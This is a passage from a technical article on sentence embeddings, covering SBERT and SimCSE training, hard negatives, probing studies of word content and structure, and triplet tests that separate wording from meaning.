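Suppose the second mask leaves only the two occurrences of "the" in "the dog bit the man". Thousands of sentences fit what remains, so the decoder has to recover "dog", "bit" and "man" from the embedding. It also needs their order, or it might produce "the man bit the dog". The decoder has only one transformer layer, which limits how well it can predict words from the visible ones and how complex an encoding it can decode. Training therefore favours an encoder that stores the words in a fairly accessible form, unlike the autoencoder that scored 17.5% on word content, though only a probe could confirm that it does.

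The extra loss rewards an embedding for preserving the exact wording of its sentence. "The dog bit the man" and "a hound sank its teeth into some guy" mean nearly the same thing but share no words, so the decoder needs different information to reconstruct each one, and nothing in the loss brings their embeddings closer together.

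## What training on sentence pairs keeps and discards

Sentence-pair training directly trains the encoder to place "the dog bit the man" near "a hound sank its teeth into some guy", which reconstruction does not. It usually fine-tunes a model already trained by masked or next-token prediction. Of the two best-known methods, SBERT uses a classifier to compare the two embeddings, while SimCSE includes their cosine similarity directly in the loss.

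### SBERT's classifier

BERT can judge how similar two sentences are by processing them together, but this requires a separate run for every pair. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) calculated that finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences would take about 50 million runs, or 65 hours. Embedding all 10,000 sentences once takes about five seconds, and comparing the embeddings by cosine similarity adds almost no time.

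To make those cosines useful, they trained BERT on about a million sentence pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI, two datasets that label each pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The same encoder embeds both sentences by mean pooling, and a classifier predicts the label from the embeddings $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$:

$$\mathbf{o} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,[\mathbf{u};\ \mathbf{v};\ |\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{v}|]\big)$$

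The input consists of the two embeddings and their coordinate-by-coordinate differences, joined end to end, for a total of 2,304 numbers with BERT-base. For each of the three labels, $W$ holds one weight per input number. The loss is the negative log of the probability given to the correct label, and training adjusts both $W$ and the encoder. After one pass through the data, the user discards $W$ and compares embeddings by cosine similarity.

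Training on the differences $|\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{v}|$ can lead the encoder to discard word information. Suppose one coordinate distinguishes "dog" from "hound", and $W$ raises the contradiction score when the difference in that coordinate is large. Bringing the two values closer together then lowers the loss on each entailment pair that has "dog" in one sentence and "hound" in the other.

This loss does not include the cosine. Like the masked language modelling loss, it does not fix the scale of each coordinate, because $W$ can cancel any change of scale. Reimers and Gurevych's results show that training still produces much better cosines than BERT's, but these can be improved. In *SimCSE*, Gao, Yao and Chen (2021) whitened SBERT's embeddings, which raised its average correlation over seven similarity datasets from 74.9 to 77.0.

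### SimCSE's contrastive loss

SimCSE puts the cosine into the loss. For each sentence in a batch of $N$, the encoder must pick out its match from the matches of all the sentences in the batch:

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(\mathbf{h}_i, \mathbf{h}_i^+)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\cos(\mathbf{h}_i, \mathbf{h}_j^+)/\tau}}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the embedding of sentence $i$, and $\mathbf{h}_i^+$ is the embedding of its match, called the positive. The other sentences' matches serve as negatives. The temperature $\tau$ controls how sensitive the loss is to small differences in cosine similarity. Gao and colleagues got their best results with $\tau = 0.05$.

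In the unsupervised version, each sentence is its own positive. The encoder processes it twice with dropout, which switches off a random tenth of the network's internal values, so the two embeddings differ slightly. After training on a million Wikipedia sentences, the encoder scored 82.5 on the STS-B development set, compared with 71.1 without dropout. Deleting one word from one of the copies gave 75.9, and replacing a word with a synonym gave 77.4.

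In unsupervised training, both copies of a sentence contain the same words in the same order, so the loss doesn't push the encoder to ignore wording. Cropping the text would, because some words would then appear in only one copy. Gao and colleagues found that cropping lowered STS-B scores, but *Cropping outperforms dropout as an augmentation strategy for self-supervised training* (2025) reports that cropping did better in tests that include MTEB and nearest-neighbour classification. The better kind of positive pair may depend on the test.

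The supervised version takes its positives from labelled datasets. Gao and colleagues trained on equal samples of 134,000 pairs from several sources. They also measured lexical overlap for three of them, as an F1 score between the two sentences' words:

| Pairs used as positives | Lexical overlap | STS-B development set |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 39% | 84.1 |
| Neutral | – | 82.6 |
| Duplicate questions from Quora | 60% | 81.8 |
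| Captions of the same photograph | – | 81.5 |
| Paraphrases made by machine translation | 55% | 79.7 |
| Contradiction | – | 77.5 |

Entailment pairs gave the best result. Gao and colleagues point to their quality and low word overlap, which makes word matching less useful for finding the positive. More surprisingly, the encoder in the last row, which learns to treat contradictory sentences as matches, still scores 77.5, higher than the unsupervised version that deletes a word. A contradiction in these datasets usually describes the same people or things as the original sentence. An encoder can evidently score well on STS-B by recognising this, whether or not it can tell agreement from contradiction.

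### What a batch of unrelated sentences rewards

Suppose the sentence is "the dog bit the man", its positive is "a dog has bitten a man", and the three negatives are about loans, rivers and football. The cosine is 0.9 with the positive and 0.3 with each negative. At a temperature of 0.05, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{18}}{e^{18} + 3e^{6}} = \log\left(1 + 3e^{-12}\right) \approx 0.00002$$

The encoder has almost nothing left to learn from this batch, and it could have reached such a low loss by matching words. A larger batch hardly changes that, since the loss is still only 0.003 with 511 such negatives.

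Now add the distractor "the man bit the dog", with a cosine of 0.95:

$$-\log \frac{e^{18}}{e^{18} + e^{19} + 3e^{6}} \approx \log(1 + e) \approx 1.31$$

The difference in the gradient is even larger. The derivative of the loss with respect to the positive's cosine is $-(1-p)/\tau$, where $p$ is the probability that the softmax gives the positive. Its size is about 0.0004 without the distractor and 14.6 with it, a factor of roughly 40,000. With the distractor, the encoder can lower the loss substantially only by using information that distinguishes the two orders of the same words. If the distractor's cosine fell to 0.7, the loss would be 0.018.

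If the temperature $\tau$ were 1, the loss would be 0.97 without the distractor and 1.31 with it, so unrelated sentences would dominate training even when a distractor was present. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, supervised SimCSE scored 86.2 at a temperature of 0.05 and only 64.0 at 1.

Training on sentence pairs should keep information about words that distinguish a sentence from the others in its batch. "Dog" is more useful than "the" because it separates a sentence from those about loans and rivers, whereas almost every sentence contains "the". Word order is of little use when no two sentences in the batch contain the same words in different orders. When a sentence and its positive are worded differently, any resulting difference between their embeddings raises the loss, so training tends to shrink it.

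### Hard negatives

A hard negative is a sentence that resembles the original but does not match it. Supervised SimCSE uses the contradictions in the entailment datasets for this, adding the embedding $\mathbf{h}_j^-$ of one contradiction per sentence to the denominator:

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(\mathbf{h}_i, \mathbf{h}_i^+)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \left( e^{\cos(\mathbf{h}_i, \mathbf{h}_j^+)/\tau} + e^{\cos(\mathbf{h}_i, \mathbf{h}_j^-)/\tau} \right)}$$

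Adding contradictions as negative examples to the full set of 314,000 entailment pairs raised the STS-B score from 84.9 to 86.2. The gain is modest, perhaps because annotators were free to contradict "the dog bit the man" with "the dog is asleep". An encoder can often tell two such sentences apart by their words.

Developers of search models usually find hard negatives by using an existing encoder to search a large collection for the documents most similar to the query. Many then remove the closest ones. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), which describes models for searching page images, keeps only negatives whose similarity to the query is below 95% of the positive's. *Fantastic (small) Retrievers and How to Train Them* (2025) uses the same threshold for text and explains that most search datasets label only a few relevant documents, so a "negative" that scores very high is often an unlabelled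 relevant document.

In the example above, the limit would be 0.855, so the filter would discard "the man bit the dog", which has a similarity of 0.95. A similarity threshold cannot separate an unlabelled paraphrase from a sentence that keeps the words but reverses the meaning. The filter uses an existing encoder's similarities, so the distractor might sometimes survive. But if those similarities depend mainly on shared words, the filter will remove the negatives that would best correct the same reliance on words in another encoder.

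One alternative is to write the negatives deliberately. *DIVER* (2025) uses a language model to write texts that reuse a query's keywords but cover an unrelated subject. For "How to grow roses", a suitable negative could be about the Wars of the Roses. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) uses negatives that share many words with the original text but contradict it, which is closer to the example of the dog and the man. *Negative Matters* (2025) generates negatives at several levels of similarity and trains on coarse distinctions before fine ones.

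Hard negatives also need careful handling during training. *KaLM-Embedding-V2* (2025) notes that negatives chosen in advance become easier as the encoder improves, so it creates new ones during training by mixing existing ones. *Omnilingual SONAR* (2026), on multilingual embeddings of text and speech, found that hard negatives significantly reduced errors on xsim++, a translation-matching test with altered sentences as decoys. Putting them in the same softmax as the ordinary negatives affected results on the plain version of the test, and using a separate loss term for each kind gave a better balance. This may be because all the candidates in a softmax share one total probability. In the example, adding the distractor cuts the pressure on each unrelated negative by a factor of 3.7.

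### BERT and SBERT on the same tests

If sentence-pair training shrinks differences in wording, probes should find less word content after it. Wang and Kuo (2020), in *SBERT-WK*, ran SentEval's ten probes and seven similarity datasets on BERT before and after SBERT's training. The probe scores are accuracies, and the last row is the mean Spearman correlation with human ratings:

| Test | BERT, mean pooling | BERT, CLS | SBERT | Average of GloVe vectors |
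|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word content | 61.1 | 50.2 | 58.9 | 80.6 |
| Sentence length | 84.1 | 68.1 | 75.6 | 71.8 |
| Tree depth | 40.1 | 34.7 | 35.6 | 36.6 |
| Top constituents | 73.7 | 75.9 | 61.5 | 66.1 |
| Swapped neighbouring words | 88.8 | 86.4 | 77.9 | 49.9 |
| Tense | 88.7 | 88.8 | 87.3 | 85.3 |
| Subject number | 85.8 | 83.4 | 79.8 | 79.3 |
| Object number | 82.5 | 78.6 | 78.4 | 77.7 |
| Out-of-place word | 66.8 | 64.9 | 62.9 | 53.2 |
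| Swapped clauses | 72.6 | 74.3 | 65.3 | 54.2 |
| Mean over similarity datasets | 60.6 | 41.2 | 72.6 | 58.7 |

Mean-pooled BERT beats SBERT on all ten probes, yet SBERT is 12 points ahead on similarity. GloVe has by far the highest word-content score but the lowest similarity score of the three. Ranking these encoders by word content would therefore put SBERT, the best one for similarity, last.

Wang and Kuo write that SBERT does consistently worse than BERT on the probes. This is true against mean-pooled BERT, but SBERT beats BERT's CLS vector on word content, sentence length and tree depth. Mean-pooled BERT is the fairer comparison because SBERT also uses mean pooling.

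Word content scores fall by only 2.2 points, less than those for any other property except tense. Scores for top constituents fall by 12.2 points, swapped neighbours by 10.9 and swapped clauses by 7.3. Training on sentence pairs thus made word order and phrase structure much harder for probes to read, but word content only slightly harder. This fits the batch example, although SBERT was trained with a classifier instead of a contrastive loss.

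Several differences besides the training objective could affect these results. SBERT was trained on about a million additional sentence pairs, more than half of them from SNLI, whose sentences describe photographs. The probes use sentences from books, so part of the drop could come from the change of subject matter. A better control would be to continue training BERT with masked language modelling on the SNLI and MultiNLI sentences and then run the same tests.

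The word-content probe was a neural network with 50 hidden units, which can give considerably lower scores than logistic regression. GloVe scores 80.6% with this probe, compared with 88.7% in Perone and colleagues' results. The small gap between BERT and SBERT might therefore grow, shrink or reverse with logistic regression.

The similarity scores also come from two methods. Wang and Kuo trained a model on the embeddings for STS-B and SICK and used raw cosines for the five older datasets. On those five alone, the mean scores are 70.9 for SBERT, 57.2 for mean-pooled BERT, 55.3 for GloVe and 34.3 for BERT's CLS vector, so SBERT's lead does not depend on the trained model.

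SBERT has a clear lead in both Wang and Kuo's study and Reimers and Gurevych's, but the ranking of BERT and GloVe is less certain. Wang and Kuo placed BERT above GloVe, while Reimers and Gurevych, using raw cosines throughout, found a mean of 61.3 for GloVe and 54.8 for mean-pooled BERT. Gao and colleagues point out that studies also differ in how they combine the parts of each older dataset. Some compute one correlation over all the pairs, while others average the correlations from each part.

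### The same pattern in newer encoders

Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher provide a more recent comparison. They probed a supervised SimCSE model based on RoBERTa and all-mpnet-base-v2, a popular successor to SBERT trained on more than a billion sentence pairs. They also proposed a new encoder that combines word vectors step by step along a sentence's grammatical tree. Their average leaves out word content and covers seven other SentEval probes:

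| Encoder | Word content | Average of seven other probes |
|---|---|---|
| Average of GloVe vectors | 86.7 | 64.5 |
| RoBERTa, mean pooling | 62.6 | 75.9 |
| Llama, mean pooling | 55.6 | 76.2 |
| SimCSE (RoBERTa) | 60.8 | 64.5 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 66.2 | 65.3 |
| New encoder with RoBERTa vectors | 40.9 | 81.9 |
| New encoder with Llama vectors | 25.4 | 81.3 |

SimCSE scores within two points of averaged RoBERTa on word content but 11 points lower on average on the other probes. The largest losses are in sentence length (82.1% to 58.7%), top constituents (75.0% to 56.7%), tree depth (42.9% to 28.9%) and swapped clauses (73.2% to 60.0%). Tense barely changes. Wang and Kuo's results show the same pattern with a different base model and loss. Pooling may explain part of the gap, since SimCSE normally uses the CLS vector. Word content is slightly more readable in all-mpnet-base-v2 than in averaged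 RoBERTa, but all-mpnet-base-v2 started from MPNet, which is not in the table.

Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher exclude word content as an outlier because recent language models do much worse on it than a bag of vectors, and because, they argue, its 1,000 classes give the probe many more parameters and so a greater risk of overfitting. The second reason is weak, since for a 768-coordinate embedding their probe with 100 hidden units has about 177,000 weights on this task, far fewer than the 768,000 of logistic regression. The more likely problem is the narrow hidden layer, as with the probes that had 50 hidden units.

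Excluding word content changes the ranking. In the full table, the new encoder with RoBERTa vectors has the highest average without word content. With word content included, it averages 76.8, behind SBERT-WK (78.3), InferSent (78.0) and Skip-Thought (77.7). The figures for those three match Wang and Kuo's, whose probe had only 50 hidden units, so the comparison is not quite even. Like the LSTM autoencoder, the new encoder scores low on word content even though it was trained partly to regenerate the text of each phrase and sentence from its embedding.

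### Which words affect the embedding most

A probe tests whether a classifier can find a word in the embedding, but not how much the word changes the embedding. Kurita, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Learning-based Sentence Encoders Implicitly Weight Informative Words*, measured the latter with integrated gradients. This method gradually changes the input from blank tokens to the real sentence and adds up how much each word contributes to the change in the output. They then compared each word's contribution with its information gain:

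$$\mathrm{KL}(w) = \sum_{w'} P(w' \mid w) \log \frac{P(w' \mid w)}{P(w')}$$

Here $P(w')$ is the frequency of word $w'$ in the whole corpus, and $P(w' \mid w)$ is its frequency in sentences that contain $w$. When $w$ is "the", the two frequencies are almost the same, so the gain is close to zero. "Guitar" makes "playing" and "music" much more likely, so its gain is high.

Kurita and colleagues also explain why a contrastive loss should favour such words. If a sentence contains $w$, its positive will tend to contain words that often occur with $w$, while the words in a random negative follow general word frequencies. $\mathrm{KL}(w)$ is the difference between these two distributions, so it roughly measures how much $w$ helps to tell the positive from the negatives.

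The table shows the percentage of the variation in word contributions that information gain explains, and the slope of the regression (multiplied by 100), for sentences from STS-B:

| Pretrained model and encoder trained from it | Explained before | Explained after | Slope before | Slope after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, CLS → unsupervised SimCSE | 0.0 | 32.4 | 0.2 | 17.3 |
| BERT, CLS → supervised SimCSE | 0.0 | 30.8 | 0.2 | 16.9 |
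| BERT, mean → SBERT | 24.4 | 22.9 | 7.9 | 16.1 |
| RoBERTa, mean → SBERT's method | 4.2 | 31.4 | 5.5 | 24.0 |
| MPNet, mean → all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.6 | 21.6 | −2.6 | 21.0 |

The slope rises in every case, so informative words have more influence after training. SBERT is a partial exception, because information gain already explained nearly a quarter of the variation in mean-pooled BERT. In example sentences, unsupervised SimCSE gave more weight than BERT to "guitar", "hat" and "horse", and less to "is" and the full stop. People who use fixed word vectors have long given informative words more weight by hand, for example with tf-idf. For all nine encoders shown here, or their close relatives, information gain leaves more than two thirds of the variation unexplained, so other properties of words and contexts must also matter.

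This weighting may help explain why word-content scores survive sentence-pair training. The standard list contains mid-frequency words and leaves out the most common ones. Many words on the list are therefore likely to be informative enough for training to preserve, and the probe never tests the words that lose influence, such as "is".

Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *Representation biases in sentence transformers*, approached the same question through similarity scores. They generated 672 sentences on the pattern "The cat quickly chases the dog", computed the cosine for every pair, and used a regression to estimate how much each shared element raises it. The units are standard deviations of the cosine, so encoders with different ranges are comparable:

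| What the two sentences share | all-mpnet-base-v2 | all-distilroberta-v1 | BERT-large, mean pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverb | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Verb | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Subject only | 1.44 | 1.45 | 0.75 |
| Object only | 1.31 | 1.45 | 0.69 |
| Both nouns, in the same roles | 2.98 | 3.08 | 1.60 |
| Both nouns, with roles swapped | 2.85 | 2.98 | 1.39 |

In the two encoders trained on sentence pairs, shared nouns raise similarity far more than a shared verb does. In averaged BERT, one shared noun raises it about as much as a shared verb. Swapping the nouns' roles lowers similarity only slightly in all three encoders, by 0.13 standard deviations in all-mpnet-base-v2 and 0.21 in BERT. Changing the verb lowers it by 0.73 in all-mpnet-base-v2, so that encoder should place "the cat chases the dog" closer to "the dog chases the cat" than to "the cat sees the dog".

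Nikolaev and Padó then added phrases such as "with big shiny eyes" after the subject. In BERT with averaged token vectors, sharing this phrase raised similarity more than sharing the verb, subject and object combined (1.62 against 1.40). In all-mpnet-base-v2, sharing the phrase raised similarity less than half as much as sharing both nouns in the same roles. A long phrase contributes many token vectors to BERT's average, but sentence-pair training seems to reduce their influence.

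The test sentences are artificial. Also, neither of the other encoders was made from BERT-large, so some of the differences may come from pretraining. Replications with other words gave similar results, so the pattern is unlikely to depend on a few unusual nouns.

### Does training erase information or rescale it?

A lower probe score alone does not show whether training removed information or only made it harder to extract. But if training only rescaled the embeddings, as whitening does, a linear probe could still recover the same properties. A large drop in probe accuracy therefore suggests that training did more than rescale the embeddings, unless the new embeddings make the probe harder to train.

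By this test, rescaling plausibly explains what happens to the words. Probes recover them about as well after SBERT or SimCSE training as before, while similarity scores rise sharply. Rescaling does not explain well what happens to word order and phrase structure, which become much harder to recover.

Rescaling alone can also produce part of the gain in similarity scores. Averaged over seven datasets, Gao and colleagues found a correlation of 56.7 for BERT, 66.3 for whitened BERT and 74.9 for SBERT, so whitening accounts for about half the gain. The rest need not come from new information, since unsupervised SimCSE reaches 76.3 without labels showing which sentences mean the same. According to Gao and colleagues, both whitening and SimCSE spread the embeddings out, but whitening also moves similar sentences apart, while SimCSE keeps them close.

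Wang and Kuo's SBERT-WK builds sentence embeddings from SBERT without further training. It combines each word's vectors from most of SBERT's layers, favouring layers where the vector changes, and then averages the words, giving more weight to those whose vectors change unevenly across layers. The 768-coordinate embedding scores 77.5% on word content, compared with 58.9% for SBERT's last layer, and its mean correlation on similarity rises from 72.6 to 75.5. SBERT's lower layers must therefore still contain word information that is hard to read from the last one. The result also shows that an encoder can improve on word content and similarity together.

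Fine-tuning on other tasks has similarly uneven effects. In *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, Mosbach and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on four tasks, including judging grammaticality and sentiment. They ran linear probes on every layer before and after fine-tuning to detect swapped neighbouring words, swapped clauses and out-of-place words. Most changes were in the upper half of the network. Fine-tuning on sentiment lowered accuracy on swapped neighbouring words and out-of-place words, especially in RoBERTa.

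Training on grammaticality made swapped words much easier to detect from the CLS vector but barely helped with mean pooling. Even the improved CLS vector did no better than mean pooling on the original model. In RoBERTa, the CLS token's attention also spread over more of the sentence in the last three layers. Training had probably moved existing information into the CLS vector instead of teaching the model more about word order. Mosbach and colleagues warn against interpreting a rise or fall in probe scores as knowledge gained or lost. They did not test word content or train encoders for similarity, so their results apply to SBERT only by analogy.

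Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, fine-tuned BERT models on tasks such as part-of-speech tagging and tracked the clusters of vectors for each label. Training pushed the clusters apart but largely preserved their relative positions. The clusters moved in different directions and by different distances, so the whole space did not simply expand. This, too, is closer to rearranging existing information than to replacing it, though the vectors could still lose some information unrelated to the labels without the clusters moving.

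Some developers try to prevent forgetting by keeping masked language modelling as a second loss. When Gao and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.1 in supervised SimCSE, average accuracy on tasks with trained classifiers rose from 85.8% to 86.2%, but the STS-B score fell from 86.2 to 85.7. These changes are small but fit the idea that trained classifiers can use token-level detail that cosine similarity cannot. Sancheti and colleagues' finding that ordinary BERT can match or beat SBERT and SimCSE as input to a larger model also fits this idea.

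### Embedding models built from large language models

A large language model's output layer has a vector for every token in its vocabulary, so researchers can look for words in an embedding without training a probe. *A Text is Worth Several Tokens* (Nie, Zhang and Wu, 2024) compared these vectors with embeddings of whole texts, produced by eight embedding models built from GPT-Neo, OPT, LLaMA and Mistral.

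For the question "What diseases are parrots prone to?", the highest-scoring tokens included "disease", "birds" and "suscept". Across 10,000 Wikipedia texts, nearly all the models had at least one token from the text among their top ten. The original language models often ranked words such as "and" and "the" highest, while the embedding models favoured words such as "game" and "November". This resembles the weighting that Kurita and colleagues found in smaller encoders. But the top tokens covered only a small share of each text's words, so the method reveals a text's key words rather than all of them.

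*Text2Token* (2025) observed the same in three embedding models. Important words from the text received high probabilities, as did words with the same stem and related words that did not appear in it. The paper then trains embeddings to predict such tokens. *Following the Autoregressive Nature of LLM Embeddings via Compression and Alignment* (2025) argues that contrastive training fits poorly with next-token models, whose vectors encode a distribution over what comes next. It trains the embedding to preserve that kind of distribution and uses it to align texts.

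Nie and colleagues also asked how contrastive training changes the embeddings. They found the main directions of variation, $\mathbf{u}_1, \mathbf{u}_2, \dots$, in the original model's embeddings and measured the average movement along each:

$$v_j = \mathbb{E}\left[(\hat{\mathbf{h}} - \mathbf{h})^{\top} \mathbf{u}_j\right]$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is a text's embedding before training and $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ the one after. Movement along the first direction dominated, and in most of the models it was a large decrease. When they adjusted this direction by hand in the original embeddings, the key words rose to the top without any training. The original model must therefore have encoded those words already, beneath a large component that most texts share.

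This is good evidence of rescaling, but it doesn't rule out erasure. The measure averages signed movements, so it is zero if training moves half the texts up along a direction and the other half down by the same amount. Losing a particular word would affect each text differently, so those changes could also cancel out.

An experiment with very hard negatives shows a clearer loss of information. In *Focus On Facts*, Adeola (2026) trained an 80-million-parameter model built on Qwen3 with a contrastive loss at a temperature of 0.05. Each positive was a rewrite that kept the facts of a text but was about five times as long on average. Each hard negative was a near-copy with one fact changed, such as "beryllium" for "magnesium". Training made the model much better at ranking the rewrite above the near-copy, though it still failed in most cases.

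Entailment became harder to read from the embeddings. Adeola gave classifiers the same input as SBERT's, $\mathbf{u}$, $\mathbf{v}$ and $|\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{v}|$, and tested them on SNLI:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine, entailment pairs | 0.523 | 0.889 |
| Mean cosine, contradiction pairs | 0.299 | 0.804 |
| Logistic regression, three labels | 71.1% | 52.9% |
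| Boosted decision trees, three labels | 67.0% | 52.2% |

Adeola attributes the drop to omissions. "A person in an orange shirt reaching up" entails "A person is reaching up", but the second sentence leaves out the shirt, and the training penalises any missing fact. The cosines also moved much closer together, which could explain part of the drop by making small differences hard for logistic regression to learn. It cannot explain all of it, because accuracy also fell by 15 points for decision trees, which split each coordinate at a threshold and so are unaffected by its scale.

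## Tests that keep the words and change the meaning

Sentences that mean the same thing usually share words, so on ordinary sentence pairs a similarity score based on wording looks much like one based on meaning. To separate the two, a tester needs to compare a sentence with two others, one that has nearly the same words but a different meaning and one that has the same meaning in different words. An encoder that relies on wording will score the first as more similar to the original.

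### How a triplet test works

Each item in a triplet test has an anchor, a paraphrase and a distractor. The example below comes from SugarCrepe++, a dataset of image captions. Overlap is the percentage of all the distinct words in a sentence and the anchor that appear in both.

| Role | Sentence | Overlap with anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor | A motorcycle is parked inside of a building. | – |
| Paraphrase | The building contains the parked motorcycle. | 33% |
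| Distractor | A motorcycle is parked outside of a building. | 75% |

In the simplest version, an encoder passes if the anchor has a higher cosine with the paraphrase than with the distractor, so guessing succeeds half the time. Rizwan and colleagues use a stricter rule, under which the anchor and paraphrase must be closer to each other than either is to the distractor. Over a set $T$ of triplets $(a, p, d)$, the success rate is

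$$SR = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{(a,p,d) \in T} \mathbb{1}\big[\,\delta(a,p) < \min\{\delta(a,d),\ \delta(p,d)\}\,\big]$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. The distance $\delta$ is the straight-line distance between two embeddings after scaling both to length 1. It equals $\sqrt{2 - 2\cos}$, so a smaller distance always means a higher cosine. If the three distances were random, the right one would be the smallest a third of the time.

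Suppose an encoder gives the motorcycle sentences a cosine of 0.80 for anchor and paraphrase, 0.93 for anchor and distractor, and 0.75 for paraphrase and distractor. The distances are 0.63, 0.37 and 0.71, so the encoder fails because the anchor is closer to the distractor than to the paraphrase. If the cosine between anchor and distractor were 0.78, their distance would be 0.66 and the encoder would pass. The distractor can still have a high cosine with the anchor, as long as the paraphrase has a higher one.

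In either case, a word-content probe could identify the words of all three sentences perfectly. A bag of vectors always fails when the distractor only reorders the anchor's words.

### Negation, roles and two-word phrases, 2018 to 2021

Zhu, Li and de Melo (2018), in *Exploring Semantic Properties of Sentence Embeddings*, made small edits to sentences from existing datasets to build triplets of an anchor, a paraphrase and a distractor, and had people check the results. In the negation set (674 triplets), the anchor might be "A rabbit is jumping over the fence". The paraphrase replaces "jumping" with "hopping", and the distractor replaces "is jumping" with "is not jumping". In the role set (445 triplets), the anchor "Lilly loves Imogen" has the paraphrase "Imogen is loved by Lilly" and the distractor "Imogen loves Lilly". In the word-order set (623 triplets), the distractor is the anchor cut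 in two with the second part moved to the front, which usually makes it ungrammatical.

The table gives the percentage of triplets that each encoder ranked correctly, next to the word-content scores that Perone and colleagues found for the same methods:

| Encoder | Word content | Negation | Swapped roles | Scrambled order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-mean | 98.9 | 6.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| InferSent | 95.2 | 91.1 | 2.2 | 72.9 |
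| Average of GloVe vectors | 88.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Skip-Thought | 79.6 | 78.2 | 4.7 | 99.8 |
| Sent2Vec | – | 42.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Words are easiest to recover from p-mean embeddings, which also score worst on negation. Both p-mean and averaged GloVe vectors score far below 50%, so they systematically get negation wrong. Adding "not" adds one vector to the average and leaves the others unchanged, while a synonym replaces one of the vectors. With GloVe, the mean cosine similarity to the anchor sentence was 0.988 for the negated sentence and 0.974 for the paraphrase.

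InferSent did much better on negation, probably because it was trained on entailment data, where negation often marks a contradiction. In 85.8% of cases, it placed a sentence like "there is no girl cutting butter" closer to "a girl isn't cutting butter" than to the affirmative sentence. But it did poorly on roles, nearly always placing the role-swapped sentence closer to the original than it placed the passive version.

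Skip-Thought is almost perfect when the word order is scrambled but almost always fails when the subject and object are swapped. It can evidently detect a badly formed sentence, but "Imogen loves Lilly" is as well formed as the anchor, "Lilly loves Imogen". An encoder can therefore detect a change in word order without representing who did what.

Two-word phrases allow tighter control because a tester can keep the words fixed. Yu and Ettinger (2020), in *Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers*, compared cosines with human similarity ratings for 3,345 pairs of phrases, using every layer of BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT, XLNet and XLM-RoBERTa. Cosines between averaged token vectors correlated well with the ratings. Yu and Ettinger then kept only the 410 pairs that contain the same two words in opposite orders. People rated "adult female" and "female adult" as quite similar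 (0.81 out of 1), but "law school" and "school law" much less so (0.38). On these pairs the correlations dropped sharply, often to about zero. Placing the phrases in full sentences helped somewhat, but the best correlation was still below 0.3.

A trained classifier detected paraphrases with over 90% accuracy on ordinary phrase pairs, but it did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing when every pair shared exactly half its words. In that harder test it had to recognise, for example, that "communication infrastructure" matches "telecommunications infrastructure" but not "data infrastructure". A classifier can correct for scale, so poor scaling does not fully explain the failure. However, this classifier received only the two vectors joined end to end, without the differences and products that SentEval supplies, which made it harder to learn to compare the vectors.

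In *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Composition in Transformers*, Yu and Ettinger (2021) tested whether fine-tuning the same five models would help. One training set, PAWS-QQP, has 11,988 pairs of questions with high word overlap, labelled as paraphrases or not. The models reached accuracies between 80% and 91% on this task, but their correlations on the 410 reversed phrases mostly stayed the same or got slightly worse.

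The reason may be a shortcut that remains in PAWS-QQP even though the dataset controls word overlap. Many of its pairs were made by swapping words, and words tend to move further in pairs that are not paraphrases. A classifier given only the swap distance, relative to sentence length, reached 71% accuracy. Yu and Ettinger do not report the accuracy of always choosing the more common label, so it is unclear how much of the 71% comes from distance. But the fine-tuned models also tended to answer "not a paraphrase" when the distance was large.

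The other training set had about 215,000 phrases of different lengths labelled for sentiment. Training on it raised BERT's best correlation from about 0.2 to 0.39, with the clearest gain in the CLS vector at the fourth layer, but it made RoBERTa worse.

### Shared words in newer language models

Rizwan and colleagues ran triplet tests at every layer of the models they had probed for token identity. The models were the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, and two embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM-Embedding, which is built on Gemma 3.

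Their easier triplets come from CounterFact, a dataset of facts about named entities. The anchor "Justin Fleming was originally from" has the paraphrase "Justin Fleming was native to" and the distractor "Andrew Durante is originally from". From 5,000 facts they made 125,000 triplets. The harder triplets are 4,752 captions from SugarCrepe++, with five kinds of change:

| Change | Anchor | Distractor |
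|---|---|---|
| Replace an object | Time pieces displayed on the wall | Time pieces displayed on the ceiling |
| Replace an attribute | A table with open pizza boxes | A table with closed pizza boxes |
| Replace a relation | A motorcycle parked inside a building | A motorcycle parked outside a building |
| Swap objects | A child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake | A child looks at a spoon and holds a cupcake |
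| Swap attributes | A person opens a hydrant and brown water flows out | A person opens a brown hydrant and water flows out |

(The captions here are slightly shortened.)

Both embedding models were nearly perfect on CounterFact. On SugarCrepe++, they did best when the main object changed and much worse when only an attribute or a relation changed. One would expect this pattern from contrastive training on batches of unrelated sentences, and it agrees with Nikolaev and Padó's results on shared nouns.

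In the pretrained and instruction-tuned models, the success rate of averaged token vectors often dipped in the middle layers and then recovered. The success rate of the last token's vector tended to stagnate over the same layers, and on CounterFact it was consistently lower than that of the averaged vectors. The pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of each model had similar success rates in roughly the first half of the layers, after which the instruction-tuned version improved faster. Even in the top layers, these models often failed on SugarCrepe++.

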